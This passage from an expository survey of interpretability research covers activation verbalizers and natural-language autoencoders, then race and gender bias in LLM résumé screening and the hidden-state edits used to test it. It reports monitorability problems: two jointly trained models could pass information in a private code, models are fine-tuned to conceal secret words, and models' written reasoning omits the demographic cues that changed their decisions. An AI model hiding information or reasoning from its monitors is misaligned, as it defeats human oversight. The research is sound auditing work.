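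The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains one special token, whose embedding the software replaces with the rescaled hidden state. The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off at the layer that produced the hidden state. It processes the description and applies a learned linear map to its own hidden state at the last token. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

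$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right].$$

Here $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for the hidden state $h$, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction. All hidden states are first scaled to length 1.

When the researchers started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received a hidden state in place of a word. They therefore first trained both models on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the corresponding hidden states, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude had seen only the texts, so its descriptions were guesses about another model's internals.

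The next stage trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. At each step, it described a batch of hidden states, and training made the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor trained on the same descriptions. A penalty kept the verbalizer from changing its earlier writing style too much.

The researchers measured progress by the share of variance explained:

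$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

A reconstructor that always returned the average hidden state $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The finished system is also slow to use, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each hidden state.

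### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The loss compares hidden states with hidden states and never checks what the words mean. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can certify that a reader will understand the text correctly. Suppose a rule $\sigma$ exchanges "approve" and "deny" in every description, and the reconstructor exchanges them back before it starts. Then

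$$AR\left(\sigma^{-1}\left(\sigma\left(AV(h)\right)\right)\right) = AR\left(AV(h)\right),$$

so the score stays exactly the same, but anyone reading the description would get the decision backward. The same holds for any reversible change of vocabulary. Only the warm start and the penalty tie the words to their ordinary meanings. In early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some descriptions turn into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

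An experiment by Zhang and Turner, described by Denamganaï, suggests that the possibility shown by the proof matters in practice. They warm-started one autoencoder on implausible descriptions. After full training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal autoencoder. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is enough to identify a hidden state. A false sentence can be enough. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example from a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then as Scott Gellell, then as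 Tracy Ellzell. The repeated "ell" in these wrong names might still help a reconstructor recover a hidden state that encodes "Grizzell."

A good reconstruction can also leave out what an auditor most wants to know. In Tripathy and Buckmann's loan study, the average difference between Black-named and White-named applications was about 1% of the size of a hidden state. For a vector of length 1, omitting a difference of that size adds only about 0.0001 to the squared error. Training therefore barely penalizes the verbalizer for omitting it, even in a model whose decisions depend on it.

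### Checking the claims one by one

Because of these problems, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness claim by claim. Each claim must be true of the hidden state and grounded in it. Researchers usually can't check this directly, but they can check claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check those claims and found that many were false. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

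Lek and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They also gave a separate language model only the descriptions and asked it about the original texts.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
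| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The descriptions therefore contain a lot of information about the text, even though most of their individual claims fail the check. The failure rates may overstate the problem somewhat, because the judge also counts a claim as unsupported if the text doesn't confirm it. A correct statement about what the model predicts will come next could fail for that reason.

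When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. This conflicts with the flat rate that Anthropic reported, though the models, judges and definitions differed. Lek and colleagues also propose training the reconstructor to use the description to remove noise from a hidden state instead. This training kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims, but it doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

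Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's claims about themes were more reliable than its claims about details. For one text, it correctly identified the subject as records of Korea's Joseon dynasty but also named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true.

They then deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All these rules of thumb come from claims about the input, and nobody knows how well they apply to claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

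Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions could at least help a reader reject a false account of a conversation. The test used a short true account and up to eight copies with one or two facts changed. Some altered copies looked suspicious even without information about the conversation, so the baseline was the score of a language model monitor given the description from a different conversation. With the right description, the monitor closed about 12% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B, and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. With the conversation itself, it closed nearly all of the gap. The monitor could usually tell which conversation a Qwen description came from, so those descriptions captured the subject but lost most of the details.

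### Paraphrased and edited descriptions

Two models trained together might develop a private code, such as one that hides information in word order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the paragraphs of the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the effect did not grow during training, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text. Condensing a description to two or three sentences reduced the variance explained much more, but condensing also removes information. Denamganaï replaced the reconstructor with one from another model family and found no sign that a private code helped the Qwen pair distinguish true accounts from false ones. The Gemma pair did appear to share some conventions that the outside reconstructor missed.

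An edited description can also serve as an intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it," and normally completed the second with "rabbit." At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse," "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese," and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference $\Delta$ between the two reconstructions to the model's hidden state at that one token:

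$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house." The intervention worked about half the time. Other attempts produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat." Replacing the hidden state outright with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's behavior.

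This shows that the reconstructor can turn a change of words into an effective steering vector. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because adding a "mouse" direction might produce "mouse" even if the model had no plan involving a rabbit.

A second experiment addresses part of this concern. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the system prompt. Steering the model with the vector difference between the original and edited descriptions produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it must have worked through something related to the reward. But the original behavior changed with small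 details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### A hint that the descriptions never mention

Claims about the input are easy to check, but anyone who has the input can learn about it without a verbalizer. Denamganaï therefore also tested a fact that isn't in the text: whether a hint caused a model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. As in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, the hint changed the answer in some cases and in others pointed to the option the model would have chosen anyway. Only a separate run without the hint can distinguish these cases.

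Linear probes could partly distinguish these cases from the hidden state just before the answer. Their AUROCs on two sets of questions were 73% and 72% for Qwen and 87% and 76% for Gemma. In a smaller set of Qwen's questions, every hint pointed to a wrong option, so a probe could not succeed just by recognizing wrong hints. The AUROC on that set was 84%, but with a wide margin of error.

None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and that an answer was due. A language model given these descriptions could barely determine whether the hint had mattered. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, but it received only the generic request "Describe this text," so a direct question about the hint might have worked. The experiment also covered only one token position, and descriptions of other tokens might mention the hint.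 Still, an auditor who read only these descriptions would have missed an influence that a simple probe could detect.

### Whose knowledge the text contains

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge of the world. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether its answers reveal anything that the input text and this knowledge could not supply. They first used a common benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses. A question-answering verbalizer of the *LatentQA* type, working from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, was right 64% of the time on average. The ordinary Llama model, given the input text but no hidden states, also scored 64%. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer scored 61%, lower than the 68% achieved from the text alone.

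Next, they trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method did as well as the verbalizer on most of the benchmark's tasks. A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge, and a high score on this benchmark can't rule that out.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people and asked the verbalizer about them. In the first version, each person's country, favorite food and other traits fit the stereotype the name suggests, and the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the traits and trained a new target model, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned.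 When the traits were made-up words, the verbalizer got nothing right.

They also tried the reverse, giving the verbalizer facts about invented people that the target had never learned. A faithful translation could not have contained those facts, yet the verbalizer produced them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the trait. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each trait had at most ten possible values, but the higher rates are well above chance.

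This failure is a particular problem for research on bias. A verbalizer given a hidden state from a model processing a loan application could recover the applicant's name and write that the applicant is probably Black, because the verbalizer itself associates the name with race. The text would look like evidence that the loan model had inferred the applicant's race, even if it had not.

Li and colleagues tested verbalization methods that predate natural-language autoencoders, using 8-billion-parameter models. Natural-language autoencoders have the same problem, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and so has the same prior knowledge. Denamganaï acknowledges that the experiments with Qwen and Gemma can't distinguish information that came from the hidden state from information the verbalizer already had.

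### Secret words that the verbalizer cannot know

The best reply to this objection comes from experiments on models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon," without ever saying it. The verbalizer has not had this training, so it can't identify the word from its own knowledge.

In the tests by Torrielli and colleagues, the oracle received hidden states from a prompt such as "Hint me," before the model had given any clues about its secret word. The prompt contains no information about the word, so reconstructing the prompt would not help the oracle. A random guess from the list of 20 secret words would be right 5% of the time. Four oracles, based on models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, were right 17% to 65% of the time, so they must have obtained the word from the hidden states.

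Natural-language autoencoders can also do this to some extent. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers, without further training, to 12 models that concealed the words "moon," "ship" or "snow." The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The 12 models are trained to give hints, so a verbalizer might in some cases infer the word from the hints instead of detecting the word itself.

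In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's hidden states from those of the fine-tuned model and had the verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training. The subtraction is a useful control because it removes much of what both models represent, including the input text.

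These results show that verbalizers can report information they could only have gotten from the hidden states, but they don't show that a given statement in an audit came from there. A secret word is also unusually easy to detect, because fine-tuning a model on a single word leaves a strong trace, whereas a model that has learned facts about many people may represent each fact only weakly. Torrielli and colleagues note that even the newer activation oracles give few correct answers about the invented people.

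### Confidence and blind spots

An oracle's wrong answers read much like its right ones, so an auditor needs a measure of confidence. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five confidence measures on the secret-word task, using 6,000 samples for each measure and oracle. Asking the oracle to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle reported 100% for both a correct answer and a wrong one, and its average rating was higher when it was wrong.

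When the oracle answered in free text, the best-calibrated measure of its confidence came from asking the same question 20 times and taking the share of the most frequent answer. In the example above, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. If the researchers already knew the 20 possible words, they could instead have the oracle assign a probability to each. This was more accurate for every oracle, partly because it excluded generic words such as "secret", and in one case it more than doubled the share of correct answers.

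An auditor of a loan model could draw up a similar list of protected attributes, but the oracle would have to pick one of them even if the decision depended on something else. Failing to find an attribute is also weak evidence that it is absent, because the oracle's accuracy can depend on which layer the hidden states come from. For one of the 27-billion-parameter models, the oracle was right 41% of the time with hidden states from three quarters of the way through the layers, but only 6% with those from the middle.

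Training an oracle on the model under audit can make it less accurate, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to conceal one of five words and trained a separate oracle on the hidden states of each copy. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%.

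The failing oracles still contained the information, since a linear probe could identify the word inside them far more often than chance. The word's probability dropped in the later layers, where the oracle forms its answer. Removing the oracle's additional training from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the probability. When a model concealed both "leaf" and "moon," an oracle trained on a "leaf" model still tended to miss "leaf" but gave "moon" a much higher probability.

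The gap was smaller for models that had learned to refuse all questions about their secret, and the experiment covered only one base model and five words. If the effect extends to other concepts, an oracle trained on a biased model could be worst at reporting the attribute that is always present in that model's hidden states. Comparing its answers with those of an oracle trained on the model before fine-tuning would help reveal this weakness.

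## Removing race and gender from hidden states to see whether decisions change

A probe or a verbalizer can show that a hidden state contains information about an applicant's race, but not that the decision depends on it. To test that, researchers edit the hidden state as the model runs. The prompt, the weights and everything the model computed before the edit stay the same, so apart from random sampling, any change in the decision must come from the edit. If an edit meant to neutralize race closes a gap in decisions between racial groups, the model was probably using something that the edit neutralized. That could be something other than race if the edit also changed other information.

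### Steering, projection and the neutral midpoint

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to a hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d.$$

The sign of $\alpha$ determines which way steering pushes the hidden state along the direction. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise from sentences by self-described experts and novices. When Llama-3-8B screened 111 résumés, adding this direction raised the share it would hire from 95.3% to 98.9%, and subtracting it cut the share to 41.2%. Steering shows that later layers respond to a direction, but it can push a hidden state further than any real applicant would, as it did in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study.

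To test whether a model uses information that is already there, researchers take the information out. With a direction $u$ of length 1, they can project it out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

Every hidden state then has the value 0 along $u$. The alternative is to give every hidden state the value halfway between the averages of the two groups, $r_+$ and $r_-$:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\right), \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u.$$

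Suppose Black-named applicants average 14 along the race direction and White-named applicants average 10. Projection moves an applicant from 13 to 0, far outside the normal range, while the midpoint edit moves the same applicant to 12. Both edits erase the differences between applicants along this direction, but the midpoint edit leaves hidden states closer to what the later layers normally receive. Karvonen and Marks found in preliminary tests that projection worked on two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so they used the midpoint edit.

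### Anti-bias instructions that stop working

Karvonen and Marks had language models screen 111 real information technology résumés. Each résumé appeared under several names, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him), with the qualifications unchanged. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another forbade discrimination against or in favor of disadvantaged groups. A third was to check the assessment for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement of fair hiring principles.

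When the job description was minimal, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black-named candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White-named ones. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Averaged over the four instructions, gaps reached 12 points, and some single combinations reached 15.

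Every gap favored Black candidates over White ones or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The direction was the same with details from Meta, General Motors and Palantir, and it didn't change when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. The size of the gaps was less consistent. When the commercial models wrote a short justification before answering, the racial gap with Meta's details vanished, but it returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Even these more realistic prompts lacked the detailed job description that real screening would normally involve.

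Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for words related to race and gender, also had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of either. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason before it answers, in a setting where it favored Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never acknowledged either. In one published pair, Claude called Tamika Williams's government experience transferable and accepted her, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

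Some of the 63 reversals may be noise, but noise would not consistently favor the same groups.

### Closing the gap from inside

Karvonen and Marks made the midpoint edit in four open models. They took the race and gender directions from short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, without using any of the résumés. Each direction was a difference of means, with every coordinate divided by its standard deviation. They then ran the models on the résumés and moved the hidden state at every layer and token position to the midpoint along both directions. After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5.

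In a second test, the researchers removed the names from the résumés and added a line about membership in a college alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or predominantly White (Georgetown and Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. The same edit largely closed this gap too, even though the directions it used came from names.

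This suggests that the names and colleges affected the decisions through something they have in common. Race is the obvious candidate, but Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige, region or academic focus. They paired colleges from the same cities and of broadly similar standing, which limits some of these alternatives. A direction derived from names may also capture more than race, because names can suggest social class or region. If a college and a name both suggest a certain background, an edit could remove that association from both.

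*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) provides more evidence that removing names does not make a résumé anonymous. Across 18 models, candidates' language skills helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. In this Singapore-based study, résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women, so the direction of bias that Karvonen and Marks found is not universal.

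The edit had some unwanted effects. The table shows how it changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of all candidates the models would interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
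| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Correcting bias can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate, although Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to it. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the rate for White candidates to that for Black candidates would increase the overall rate by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap could add about another 6. That makes about 12 points in total, so the edit probably also made the model less selective in general. With the minimal job description, no model's interview rate changed by more than 1.8 points.

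### Smaller gaps in later models

Karvonen and Marks tested models that were in use in 2025. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan later tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored White-associated names by 2.1 points. The 13 newer models either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black-associated names, by at most 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or gender.

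This supports the direction of the bias that Karvonen and Marks reported, but not its size. The prompts probably account for some of the difference. Gao and colleagues named the employer in their prompts but included no text about its culture, and in their test Gemini 2.5 Flash, which appears in both studies, favored Black-associated names by only 0.4 points. Arcuschin and colleagues, who also found that biases favored women and minorities, suggest that safety training may have overcorrected. They say researchers could test this properly by comparing a model before and after that training.

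*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores or rankings by GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. However, both models' results varied enough between runs that they could have hidden a small bias. When the models scored the same CVs seven times, an average of 30% of a pool's usual top five dropped out of the top five in any one run with Luna, and 18% with Sol. The models also scored candidates on a fixed list of seven criteria, which may leave less room for bias than a yes-or-no question without set criteria.

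Neither audit edited hidden states or examined written reasoning. They indicate whether newer models still have gaps of this kind, but not whether the midpoint edit would close them.

### What a closed gap establishes

Karvonen and Marks found bias that commercial models did not mention in their reasoning, but they could not edit those models' hidden states. They edited the hidden states of open models but did not report a similar check of those models' reasoning. The two results are consistent, but they don't establish that the midpoint edit would have changed Claude's decisions on the 63 résumés.

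In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) edited models' hidden states and also checked the same models' reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature whose activity on hospital notes best predicted that a patient was Black. In Gemma-2 2B, this feature was active on the words "Black" and "African American," and also on mentions of cocaine and incarceration. They then strengthened the feature while the model judged whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Strengthening features for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

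The prompt required the models to state the patient's race before answering. After the edit, they usually wrote that the patient was Black, but none of their explanations cited race. This shows that a known change inside a model can alter its judgment without appearing in its explanation. However, the researchers had strengthened the feature artificially, so the experiment doesn't show how much race affected the models' ordinary judgments.

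The midpoint edit is better evidence about ordinary decisions because it only neutralizes information already in the hidden states. But Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the race direction. They also don't report a comparison with random directions, which would show how much of the effect came from disturbing the model at every layer.

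The edit may also have left some information about race in the hidden states. Subtracting along the plain difference of means would make the two groups' averages identical at that layer, so a linear probe could no longer tell the groups apart. Dividing by the standard deviations turns the direction away from that difference, so part of the difference remains. Training a new probe could show how much remains, but Karvonen and Marks report no such test.

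Even a perfectly clean edit would leave much unexplained about how a name influences the model's decision. The edit might have stopped the model from associating the name with race, or blocked that association from affecting the final answer. The result can't distinguish these possibilities because the edit covered every layer and token position. Editing a few layers or positions at a time would narrow them down. In an exploratory analysis of models that reasoned before answering, Karvonen and Marks traced influence backward through the layers to see which features mattered. Starting about 70% of the way through the model revealed features related to demographics more effectively than starting from the final output. They drew no firm conclusion because they had tested few models and had many choices about how to run the analysis.

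### Searching for a race subspace

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested two small open models on generated profiles of university and job applicants, with names associated with four racial groups. In admissions, Gemma 2B accepted White applicants about 15 percentage points more often than Black applicants. In hiring, LLaMA 3.2 3B accepted Asian applicants over 25 points more often than White applicants. Instructions not to discriminate often made matters worse, and several led Gemma to reject everyone.

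To find where the models represented race, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search. Instead of averaging two groups, this method learns a subspace, which is a set of directions taken together, from its effect on decisions. It works with pairs of applicants, a source $s$ and a target $t$. The researchers first give the target the source's name, keep the target's qualifications, and record the model's decision. They then run the target's original profile but replace one part of its hidden state $H(t)$ with the corresponding part of the source's:

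$$H(t)' = P_R^{\perp} H(t) + P_R H(s).$$

Here $P_R$ keeps only the part inside a candidate subspace $R$, and $P_R^{\perp}$ keeps everything else. If $R$ contains the information from the name that affects the decision, this edit should have the same effect on the decision as changing the name. Training adjusts $R$ so that the edit and the name change produce the same decision as often as possible. On new pairs, the decisions matched up to 85% of the time for Gemma and up to 72% for LLaMA.

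Gemma's subspace had 500 dimensions, almost a quarter of the hidden state. Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average over all races. They scored bias on a scale from 0 to 50, using the standard deviation of the model's decisions across the four races for the same qualifications. The edit cut the score by 57% in admissions, from 13.5 to 5.8, and by 38% in hiring, from 8.6 to 5.3. LLaMA's bias fell by 32% in admissions, but the edit failed in hiring.

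Projecting out Gemma's subspace cut the admissions score further, to 2.6. In hiring, it cut the score to 0 because the model rejected every applicant. Removing 500 random directions did the same in both tasks, so a bias score means little without the acceptance rate. Karvonen and Marks's edited models still interviewed between 33% and 87% of candidates, so universal rejection doesn't explain their result.

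The subspace carried over poorly to other prompts:

- From admissions to hiring, averaging cut the bias score from 7.3 to 2.7. Removing 500 random directions cut it to 4.0, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race.
- When the same admissions profile appeared as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.
- When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, averaging cut the score from 22.3 to 4.8. Averaging the entire hidden state, with no race subspace at all, cut it to 5.1.

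In the last setting, when profiles gave a name, Gemma accepted White applicants most often, but when they stated race instead, it accepted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black applicants. A subspace learned by swapping names captures the effect of names on the decision, which in this model evidently differed from the effect of stating race.

Karvonen and Marks's directions transferred much better than Nguyen and Tan's, going from artificial scenarios to real résumés. Karvonen and Marks used models several times larger, chose their directions differently, and edited every layer and token position, while Nguyen and Tan edited a single position in one layer. The studies don't show which of these differences mattered.

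Because distributed alignment search looks for whatever changes the output, it can also find a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for the source applicant and −1 for the target applicant, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the decision, but it is 0 for both applicants. Neither number explains any difference between the model's decisions about them.

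Now consider the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The source's value along it is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the target's is $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Giving the target the source's value produces

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1).$$

The edit changes the second number to 1, although it was 0 for both applicants, and the decision changes. This happens because the edit activates a dormant pathway, but it can look as if the experiment has found where the model stores race. Makelov and colleagues found real cases of this inside feed-forward layers. They argue that edits to the residual stream, where Nguyen and Tan worked, are less prone to the problem.

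### Why an edit with no effect proves little

If removing race from a hidden state doesn't change the model's decisions, the model may not use race to make them. But the edit may also have missed some of the information about race, or other components may have made up for the loss.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example of incomplete removal. Suppose a hidden state stores the same fact twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe reads only the first copy. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the later layers use the second copy, the model's behavior won't change, even though it depends on the fact.

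Jiang tested this on small models that tracked simple properties of sequences, such as whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, newly trained probes almost always recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then kept training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe could do better than guessing. Removing all of these directions reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. In one pretrained model, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, partly because the hidden states varied no more along that direction than along a random one.

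A large effect also doesn't prove that the information was removed. In another of Jiang's tests, deleting one direction reduced a model's accuracy at tracking nested brackets by nearly a third, yet a new probe could still recover the nesting depth perfectly. The model depended on the deleted copy of the information, but the information was still available.

Deleting one component can also change what other components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require any new component to become active. Suppose one component raises the score for approval by 3, and a later component reacts by lowering it by 1. Deleting the first removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2, and the experiment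 understates the first component's contribution.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a central signal, where 1 is its normal value, 0 is the neutral midpoint and −1 is its value for the opposite statement. A later direction's contribution $E_r$ roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

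A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the direction opposes the signal. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. A midpoint edit tests only $\lambda = 0$. Repeating the edit at several strengths would show whether the rest of the model responds gradually or only when the signal disappears.

Ahsan and Wallace tested realistic decisions by adding a patient's race to clinical notes, and found statistically significant differences between Black and White patients in all five combinations of task and model. They then set seven or nine race-related features to zero, depending on the model. This changed the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%, and in three of the five cases it didn't change the racial gap. The paired notes differed only in race, so race must have caused the gaps, and the edit missed most of its influence. The edit's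 small effect is therefore not evidence that race hardly mattered.

Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex notes, race is spread across the hidden state and mixed with medical concepts. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) is consistent with this. In the model OLMo-7B, changing the output of a single middle feed-forward layer consistently changed a patient's gender in the generated text. Race depended on several tokens and layers, and the researchers could only partly change it.

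## Fair decisions with unequal hidden states, and the reverse

Researchers were comparing bias inside models with bias in their behavior well before today's chatbots. Early work used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. Several methods were designed to remove gender from these vectors, and they scored well on the bias measures of the time. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested two of them in *Lipstick on a Pig* and found that they mostly hid the bias. The distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, so anyone with the vectors could recover it.

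Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, asked whether bias in the vectors predicts bias in programs that use them. They measured the vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It takes two sets of target words, such as career words $X$ and family words $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words $A$ and female words $B$. For each target word $w$, it computes

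$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w, b),$$

and then subtracts the total for $Y$ from the total for $X$. A large positive result means that career words lie closer to male words than family words do.

The researchers strengthened or weakened the bias in the embeddings, either by changing the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then trained a program on each new set of vectors and measured how its errors differed between groups. Some programs worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, the correlation between WEAT and the programs' bias was not consistent across conditions, and in most conditions it was absent or negative. The clearest exception was the pronoun task with one of the two embedding algorithms. In that task, WEAT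 and the measure of the program's bias both concern gender and careers.

Later studies suggested that mismatched tests explain part of the failure. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an internal measure correlated strongly with behavior when both used the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared when the internal measure used a different one. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reran the analysis of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with word lists drawn from the behavioral tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero could produce a clear gender gap in the pronoun task.

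### From association to decision

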